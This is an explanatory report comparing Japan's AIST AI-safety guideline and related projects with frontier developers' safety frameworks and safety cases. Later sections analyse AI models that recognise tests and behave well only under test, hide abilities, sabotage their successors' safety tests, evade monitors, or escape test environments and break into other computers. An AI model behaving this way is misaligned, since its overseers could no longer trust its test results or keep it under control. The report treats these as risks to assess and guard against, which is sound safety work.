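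Corpy used red teaming, which is good for finding faults but gives little idea of how often customers will encounter them. If 20 of 200 attacks succeed, the 10 per cent success rate depends on how skilled the testers were and which attacks they tried. A company needs a separate sample of ordinary questions to estimate the failure rate in normal use.

The protocol gives a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate something concrete to show a customer who asks how safe its chatbot is, though the customer still has to check the pass marks.

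### What 28 companies told Citadel AI

Citadel AI interviewed 28 companies about why generative AI is easy to demonstrate but hard to turn into a real service. It presented the findings in October 2025 in *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発プロジェクト速報* (2025). By 3 April 2026 it had published the full practice guide and case studies, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *Report on the Results of the NEDO Project* (2026).

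Projects tended to succeed when senior managers took responsibility for AI governance and also promoted the use of AI. Successful companies typically had written guidelines, a clear division of responsibility and an established procedure for approving projects. Many turned general principles into more specific rules and then into checklists for daily work. Some placed a team between the developers and the governance department. At the games company Sega, governance staff build trust by answering any question that developers bring them. They also track new AI functions and train all employees.

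The problems were often organisational. A company might have only one small governance team, which could not check every project by hand. The team could update its guidelines quickly, but other departments didn't always read them. Since anyone can start using generative AI, some employees planned projects without knowing the risks. Governance teams also did not know how much testing was enough, the same question that led companies to set up the AI Quality Management Initiative.

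Citadel AI had hoped to develop measures that many companies could use, but found this difficult because different applications, such as summarising contracts and answering tourists' questions, need different measures. It concluded that companies could learn more from the process of building and improving a system, so it decided to build one itself and publish each step. Its chatbot helps foreigners and others who need extra support with official procedures in Japan, answering from local governments' publications and showing its sources.

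The interviews help identify common problems, but they are weaker evidence about what causes success because Citadel AI chose companies that were already advanced in using generative AI. Finding out whether support from senior managers makes the difference would also require knowing how often projects with such support fail. Citadel AI also has a commercial interest in the finding that checking by hand is impractical.

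### The medium-term risk outlook

Much of P25006 dealt with systems that companies already use or soon will. In its "medium-term AI risk outlook 2026", AIST tries to predict risks up to five to ten years ahead and decide what research they require. It has developed a framework for describing future risks in concrete terms and compared it with one from MIT. It also lists 15 research topics, which Oiwa presented in May 2026.

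The next table groups the topics by how much they overlap with alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The grouping is approximate because it is based on the topics' titles.

| Overlap | AIST's topics, with their numbers |
|---|---|
| Strong | How AI understands safety and ethics (3); generalising beyond listed scenarios (5); connecting examples with principles (6); detecting and suppressing behaviour outside the intended scope (8); self-understanding and deferring judgement (9) |
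| Partial | Stating hidden assumptions (1); noticing when behaviour does not suit the context (11); principles for handling cultural differences (12); staying robust when new AI designs appear (14) |
| Little | Making rules machine-readable (2); improving AI's understanding of the real world (4); overcoming the limits of safety measures for single fields (7); describing regional differences systematically (10); combining technical, organisational and social measures (13); planning research and investment for sudden technical change (15) |

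The Guideline's lists of attributes can omit a hazard, such as a traffic light reflected in a window, and Topics 5 and 6 follow directly from this weakness. An AI that learned the principle behind the examples might respond properly to the reflection too. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when a model behaves well on its training examples but may have learned something other than what its developers intended.

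Topic 9 would help a care robot ask, rather than guess, when it is unsure whether a resident wants to get up. But a system that defers when unsure may still resist correction when it is confident and wrong. None of the 15 titles mentions corrigibility, alignment researchers' term for a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

The titles also do not mention deception. Most describe an AI that lacks knowledge, misunderstands a situation or meets one that nobody foresaw. More knowledge would not necessarily help with a model that understands the rules but behaves well only during testing. Work on topic 8 could still help catch such a model if the monitoring does not depend on the model's cooperation.

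Some of the other topics matter for safety but are not alignment problems. For example, a robot that follows its instructions perfectly can still hurt someone if it misjudges how slippery a floor is. Oiwa also wants researchers to prepare for many separate agents interfering with one another in the real world, as in Seo's hotel booking example, and for whatever replaces the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

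As of May 2026, AIST planned to discuss and revise the outlook with others. Oiwa gave the examples of a workshop in Japan, an AI risk group in Cambridge, a future risk group in Edinburgh and the Meridian institute in the United States. These plans are not evidence that any of the foreign groups contributed to the outlook or agree with it.

The outlook extends up to ten years ahead, but METI's two plans each fund only about a year of research. That timescale suits work on a guideline or a dataset better than research into questions such as how AI understands ethics, which may take years to produce anything a company can use.

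### How AIST works with Japan AISI

Japan AISI brings together twelve ministries and agencies and five public bodies, including AIST (Japan AISI, 2025). Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The partner bodies register their safety projects, and Japan AISI presents these projects together to the public.

The register of September 2025, Japan AISI's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025), contains 20 projects. AIST has three:

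| Project | Content | Item in P25006 |
|---|---|---|
| AIST-1 | Guidelines, guides for companies and international standards | 3 |
| AIST-2 | Methods for evaluating and managing data, models and systems | 1 |
| AIST-3 | Safety tests for particular applications | 2 |

AIST registered all three in August 2024, eight months before P25006 began, so it had settled the outline of the research well before NEDO's call. Under AIST-1, AIST has also agreed to compare Japan AISI's technical documents with ISO/IEC standards and to support Japan AISI's work with companies through the AI Quality Management Initiative.

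Registration does not by itself mean that Japan AISI took part in a project. The register lists AIST alone as responsible for its three projects, but lists Japan AISI and the National Institute of Informatics together for a project on automated red teaming, in which one language model attacks another over several turns of conversation. Their survey of existing methods includes GOAT, whose attacking model chooses among seven techniques that its developers learned from human testers. The joint project is closer to testing large language models for misuse than any of AIST's three.

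Japan AISI also advises AIST. The Cabinet Office gave it the task of keeping an overview of AI safety work across the BRIDGE projects, including P25006, and advising on that work.

AIST's influence on Japan AISI's own publications varies. Japan AISI's publication list gives dates but no individual authors, so evidence of AIST's role must come from other sources.

| Japan AISI's work | Date | Evidence of AIST's part |
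|---|---|---|
| General evaluation guide, version 1.20 | 7 July 2026 | Not established |
| Open-source evaluation tool | 12 September 2025 | Not established |
| Report on conformity assessment | 23 April 2026 | Related work on standards, but no established role in the report |
| Data quality guidebook, latest version | May 2026 | Summarises the Guideline and reproduces two of its figures |
| Robotics evaluation guide | 23 July 2026 | AIST leads Japan AISI's robotics group |

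The evaluation guide is the most important of these for companies in general. Japan AISI first published it in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025 and July 2026. AIST's generative guideline covers some of the same subjects, such as harmful answers and privacy, but this overlap is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

Japan AISI has turned mainly to companies for help with the evaluation tool. In October 2025, a month after releasing the tool, it set up a task force to work out how companies could use its evaluation environment and what to add to it. The members are Japanese and foreign companies, including NTT and SB Intuitions. According to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026), the task force wants to avoid both unsafe AI that harms people and safe AI that is so inconvenient or expensive that nobody wants it.

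Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets stated requirements. The report by Japan AISI's working group covers the EU AI Act, developments in the United States, cooperation with South Korea and certification under ISO/IEC 42001. AIST could contribute a lot to this work, since its Guideline already contains requirements that an inspector could check. But an inspector would also need fixed pass marks or a rule for setting them, which AIST usually leaves to the company.

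The best evidence of cooperation comes from robotics. In *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (2026), AIST's 中坊 lists AIST as leader of Japan AISI's robotics group, whose members include Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi, Panasonic and the Japan Quality Assurance Organization. METI's plan describes two cases for the group to test in simulation and in real surroundings. In one, a robot takes orders in a café and carries them to customers. In the other, a small vehicle drives itself on public roads while a person monitors it remotely and can take control.

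The group considers both whether a robot could hit someone and whether it could frighten them. A café robot that never touches a customer may still be unacceptable if it approaches too fast from behind. AIST's warehouse vehicle slows down near people partly to avoid frightening them.

METI expects more of AIST's research to reach Japan AISI. By March 2027, AIST is to deliver three reports on evaluating multimodal AI and AI that acts in the physical world, and a fourth on its trials with household support and collaborative robots. If Japan AISI adopts tests or criteria from these reports in its general evaluation guide, AIST's influence will be much easier to trace.

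## Comparison with frontier model safety practice

As AIST does, the largest AI developers set levels, test their models against them and decide how much protection is enough. They seem to have developed these methods independently of AIST, since the three leading companies don't cite its work in their main safety policies and much of the similarity comes from older safety engineering.

### Who cites AIST

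A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for what to do when a model acquires a dangerous capability. Four current frameworks do not mention AIST: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The developers mostly credit one another. Google lists Anthropic, OpenAI, the British government, the evaluation group METR and the industry body Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI names METR's original proposal for frontier safety policies, the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001. AIST's partner Corpy also based its test protocol on ISO/IEC 42001, but this shows only that the two sides share a source.

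AIST has worked mainly with Japanese manufacturers and IT vendors, which may help explain the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frontier safety policies, and none is Japanese.

Some Japanese companies train large language models, including Preferred Networks, which develops its PLaMo models from scratch. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company bases its rules on the government's AI Guidelines for Business and QA4AI's guideline, and also uses a list of common security risks from OWASP. The report doesn't name AIST's Guideline.

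Kenta Ohno (大野 健太), who leads AI governance at Preferred Networks, named the same two main sources at AIST's own quality symposium in March 2025. 大野 (2025) said in *Preferred Networksにおける大規模言語モデル開発と活用でのAI安全性の考え方* that companies had a growing number of examples of quality management for older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that runs a petrochemical plant, but were still looking for a way to manage the quality of language models. AIST published its generative guideline that May, but in July, 大野 (2025) still named only the government's guidelines and QA4AI's in *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み*. Some of AIST's advice may reach the company indirectly, because the annex to the government's guidelines cites the Guideline.

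The search covered these four policies and three documents from Preferred Networks. It did not cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, system cards (developers' reports on their tests of individual models), or the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. That list has 1,451 entries, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so it could well include something by AIST.

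### Two scales with nearly the same name

AIST's AISL and Anthropic's ASL both stand for "AI safety level", and both increase with the danger. An AISL specifies how reliably a component must avoid harm in one product, based on how serious the harm could be and whether people could still avoid it, whereas an ASL describes the protections for a model, based on what the model could do, whoever uses it.

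Anthropic has changed the meaning of "AI Safety Level" (ASL) twice. In 2023 it applied the term to both models and safeguards. From October 2024 it applied the term only to groups of safeguards, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes as "technical and operational measures". Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it has used the levels only for protections already in place. It no longer lists the controls that more capable models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, the policy describes what a developer would have to argue convincingly before going ahead.

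Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic keeps at least ASL-3 protections on models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include software that blocks dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find a way around it, and security against model theft.

The next table applies both scales to the railway's refund chatbot and to a small camera model in a factory, assuming the railway builds the chatbot on a model with ASL-3 protections.

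| | Refund chatbot | Camera model that must stop a robot before it hits someone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result of an error | A passenger loses money | A worker dies |
| AISL for harm to people | 0 | The same as the SIL that the stopping function needs |
| Could the model help someone make a weapon? | Yes | No, it can only report whether a person is there |
| Anthropic's protections | ASL-3 | None needed |

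If the factory adds a laser scanner that can stop the robot without relying on the camera, the camera model's AISL falls. The railway can't lower its model's ASL by limiting the chatbot to refunds, because other people can reach the same model through other products, and someone who stole a copy could remove the restrictions.

Under the Guideline, a more accurate model is usually safer. But a frontier model that answers questions about pathogens more accurately can be more dangerous, so its developer has to add protection because of that ability.

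The harms differ in size too. A single lasting disability can be enough for AISL 2. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its other framework, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. If a medical chatbot recommended a fatal dose to one patient, the harm would be far below both thresholds.

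Frontier developers also consider their competitors. Google may accept a release partly because other public models have similar capabilities and few protections, so its own would add little risk. OpenAI can relax its requirements on similar grounds, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. By contrast, a robot's AISL stays the same if a rival sells a more dangerous robot.

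Neither approach gives detailed instructions for the greatest dangers, which AIST puts at AISL 2 to 4. OpenAI's rule for its highest level, Critical, is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

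### The Guideline's steps on a general-purpose model

AIST doesn't expect anyone to apply the Guideline to the training of a foundation model. Trying it anyway shows which parts of the method depend on the system having a narrow use. Suppose a developer has trained a large general-purpose model and plans to offer it to millions of customers.

| Group | What the Guideline relies on | What the developer has |
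|---|---|---|
| A: Problem and data design | A known use and a list of cases | Countless uses and a short list of feared ones |
| B: Datasets | Data that people can sort and check | Far more text than people can read |
| C: Trained model | Right answers, and tests that resemble real use | Few fixed answers, and a model that may recognise a test |
| D: Software | Reliable programs around the model | The same need, but the model may look for gaps in them |
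| E: Operation | Records, repeated tests and a way to reverse bad updates | The same need, but some harm is irreversible |

The difficulty starts with A-0 and A-1, because the team has no particular product to analyse. Frontier developers avoid this problem by starting from a harm and working back to the abilities someone would need to cause it. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can describe a plausible path to severe harm and measure progress along it. The harm must also be one that people could not cause in the same way with older tools, and it must be immediate or irreparable. Working back from a harm resembles fault tree analysis, and the Guideline requires that analysis or an equivalent at Level 3.

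For a single danger, the team can draw up cases. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons follow five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. If testers combined these stages with ten languages and seven ways of getting around a refusal, they would have 5 × 10 × 7 = 350 combinations, of which pair-wise coverage needs only 70. This coverage is less reassuring than it is for traffic lights, because the frequency of red lights on snowy nights depends only on the weather, while an attacker who fails with the 70 combinations can try the other 280 or invent an eighth way around a refusal.

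Group B fails mainly because the training data are too large to inspect fully. If they contain ten trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 330,000 years to read them all. Random samples reveal only common faults. If inspectors check a million randomly chosen documents and find none that an attacker has planted, the usual calculation puts the share of planted documents at no more than about three in a million. A collection of ten billion documents could therefore still contain about 30,000 of them.

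Software can search all the data for particular subjects, and OpenAI lists filtering as one way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. This reverses the aim of the Guideline's B-1, which is to have enough data for every case. A developer worried about weapons may want no data on certain laboratory methods.

Under C-1, engineers check how often the model gives the right answer. Engineers testing for a dangerous ability hope the model will fail, but failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A model may fail 299 questions about weapons and then succeed when someone gives it better instructions or tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of an ability as a lower bound. It tries to test with the best tools available and with a version of the model that almost never refuses.

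The statistics also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. This is a safe assumption for a traffic-light reader that cannot tell a laboratory from a street. Now suppose that a general-purpose model acts harmfully in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those. Its failure rate under test is

(1 − 0.9) × 1% = 0.1%.

Suppose a model has a fault that appears in 1 per cent of uses but in only 0.1 per cent of tests, because the model recognises most tests and behaves correctly in them. Its chance of passing 299 tests without a failure is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74 per cent. A component with the same fault that could not recognise tests would have a 5 per cent chance. A model that recognised every test would pass them all, however many there were.

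This concern has some support. According to BISI's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. Google has a separate threshold for models whose understanding of their situation and ability to evade basic oversight might let them undermine human control. If a model may be hiding its abilities, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The Guideline has no equivalent step.

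Group D carries over much better. OpenAI's possible safeguards include restricted internet access, logs that nobody can edit and human approval of an agent's actions. AIST recommends similar software around generative models. Conventional engineers worry mostly about bugs that cause trouble by accident, but a capable model might search for bugs. OpenAI suggests letting the model try to break out of simpler, weaker versions of its security controls. If it fails, the real controls are probably strong enough, provided the model was really trying.

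Most of Group E also applies. But the Guideline relies partly on returning to an earlier version after a bad update, which doesn't undo what an agent has already done. A developer also cannot recall a stolen model, or one it has released for anyone to download.

An agent's developer also has to test whole tasks and count harm per task, because the agent could look quite safe in tests of single actions. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm and a task takes 200 actions, about 2 per cent of tasks will cause such harm.

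### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The method became much better known after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to show the regulator how they controlled major hazards. IEC 61508, from which AIST took much of its scale, belongs to the same engineering tradition but relies more on requirements that become stricter at each level.

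The safety case came to frontier AI independently of AIST. Anthropic credits it as an inspiration for the 2024 version of its safety policy. Google requires one before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. OpenAI uses much the same structure in its safeguards reports. A report might claim that people and software will stop a harmful agent in time. The safeguard could be a second model that monitors the agent, and the evidence could be how often that model catches testers playing a hostile agent.

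AIST's assessment sheets also link risks to evidence. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an agenda for AI safety research, uses engineering vocabulary too. Its chapter on trustworthy systems moves from specification and validation through design to verification.

A fixed list of requirements makes suppliers easier to compare. If two suppliers both promise Level 2 data coverage, a buyer knows roughly what each has to do. Developers who write their own arguments can adapt them to new dangers, but Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The research group GovAI worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

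### A published argument about sabotage

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report is close to a safety case, although Anthropic calls it a risk report. The company's policy at the time required an argument about misaligned goals only for models that had reached a certain ability to do AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling out that ability was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It wrote the report anyway because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

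The current policy describes what an argument of this kind has to establish. Suppose a company uses one model to write the safety tests for the next. The first model could insert a subtle flaw that lets its successor pass when it should fail. While models are weak, the developer may only need to show that they could not do this unnoticed. As models improve, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several kinds of evidence, such as code review, monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and signs that it does not tend to deceive people.

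Unlike a safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508, Anthropic's policy sets no limit on how often a failure may occur. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" instead, with good reason: nobody has useful statistics on sabotage by AI, so a precise figure might be little more than a guess. But without a limit, an outside reader will find it hard to say which result would have stopped the release.

Some of the evidence also depends on how the model under suspicion behaves. Good behaviour in tests may mean that the model has no harmful goals or that it recognised the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that future models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Monitoring in daily use helps only if the model can't tell monitored use from unmonitored use or can't avoid detection.

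Independent review is another gap. Anthropic's chief executive and one other senior officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. Since its 2026 rewrite, the policy has required a full outside review only when the public version of a report omits important information and the model it covers can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. An oversight trust can also request a review of any report. IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent of a system's makers as the required SIL rises. AIST can offer little remedy because companies that follow the Guideline usually check themselves.

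### Judging a use or judging a model

Heidy Khlaaf and Roel Dobbe, who both work in the tradition of system safety, argue that people can judge a model's safety only for a defined use. Khlaaf has proposed that developers of general models adopt the "operational design domain" used for self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Dobbe treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the software.

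Much of AIST's experience supports them, since a fault that is harmless in one product can cause harm in another. Citadel AI's difficulty in finding general measures also supports them.

Frontier researchers reply that some dangers come from the model, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Someone may steal an unreleased model that can help make weapons. A developer may also use a new model internally, where it could interfere with the next one. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development for models with critical capabilities, whether or not it plans to release them.

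In 2026, AI agents that no customer was using escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. This supports the frontier researchers' reply, because a safety analysis that began with a customer's product would have come too late. But system-safety researchers can fairly answer that a test is also a use, with operators, surroundings and network connections whose hazards the developer can analyse before starting, much as a team does under A-0.

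AIST and frontier developers both examine particular uses of a system, but they choose different ones. OpenAI's first threshold for biological weapons, for example, describes a use that OpenAI wants to prevent. It specifies a user (someone with basic technical training), a goal (making a known biological or chemical threat) and a baseline (the tools available in 2021). AIST's method starts with what a company intends its product to do, while frontier developers start with the worst things anyone could do with the model, or that the model could do by itself.

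AIST has begun to consider both malice and accidents. In the outlook on future risks, Oiwa wants researchers to recognise that the two need different measures, and to make those measures work together.

A company that builds a care robot on a frontier model would need both kinds of analysis. It can test whether the robot lifts residents safely, but it probably can't find out whether the model hides abilities during tests, so it depends on what the model's developer discloses. The developer can't foresee every accident in a care home and needs reports from the people who run the robot. Google uses information about incidents after release to update its safety cases, but only for the severe risks in its framework, and leaves other harms to separate policies. A robot dropping a resident would normally fall outside that framework.
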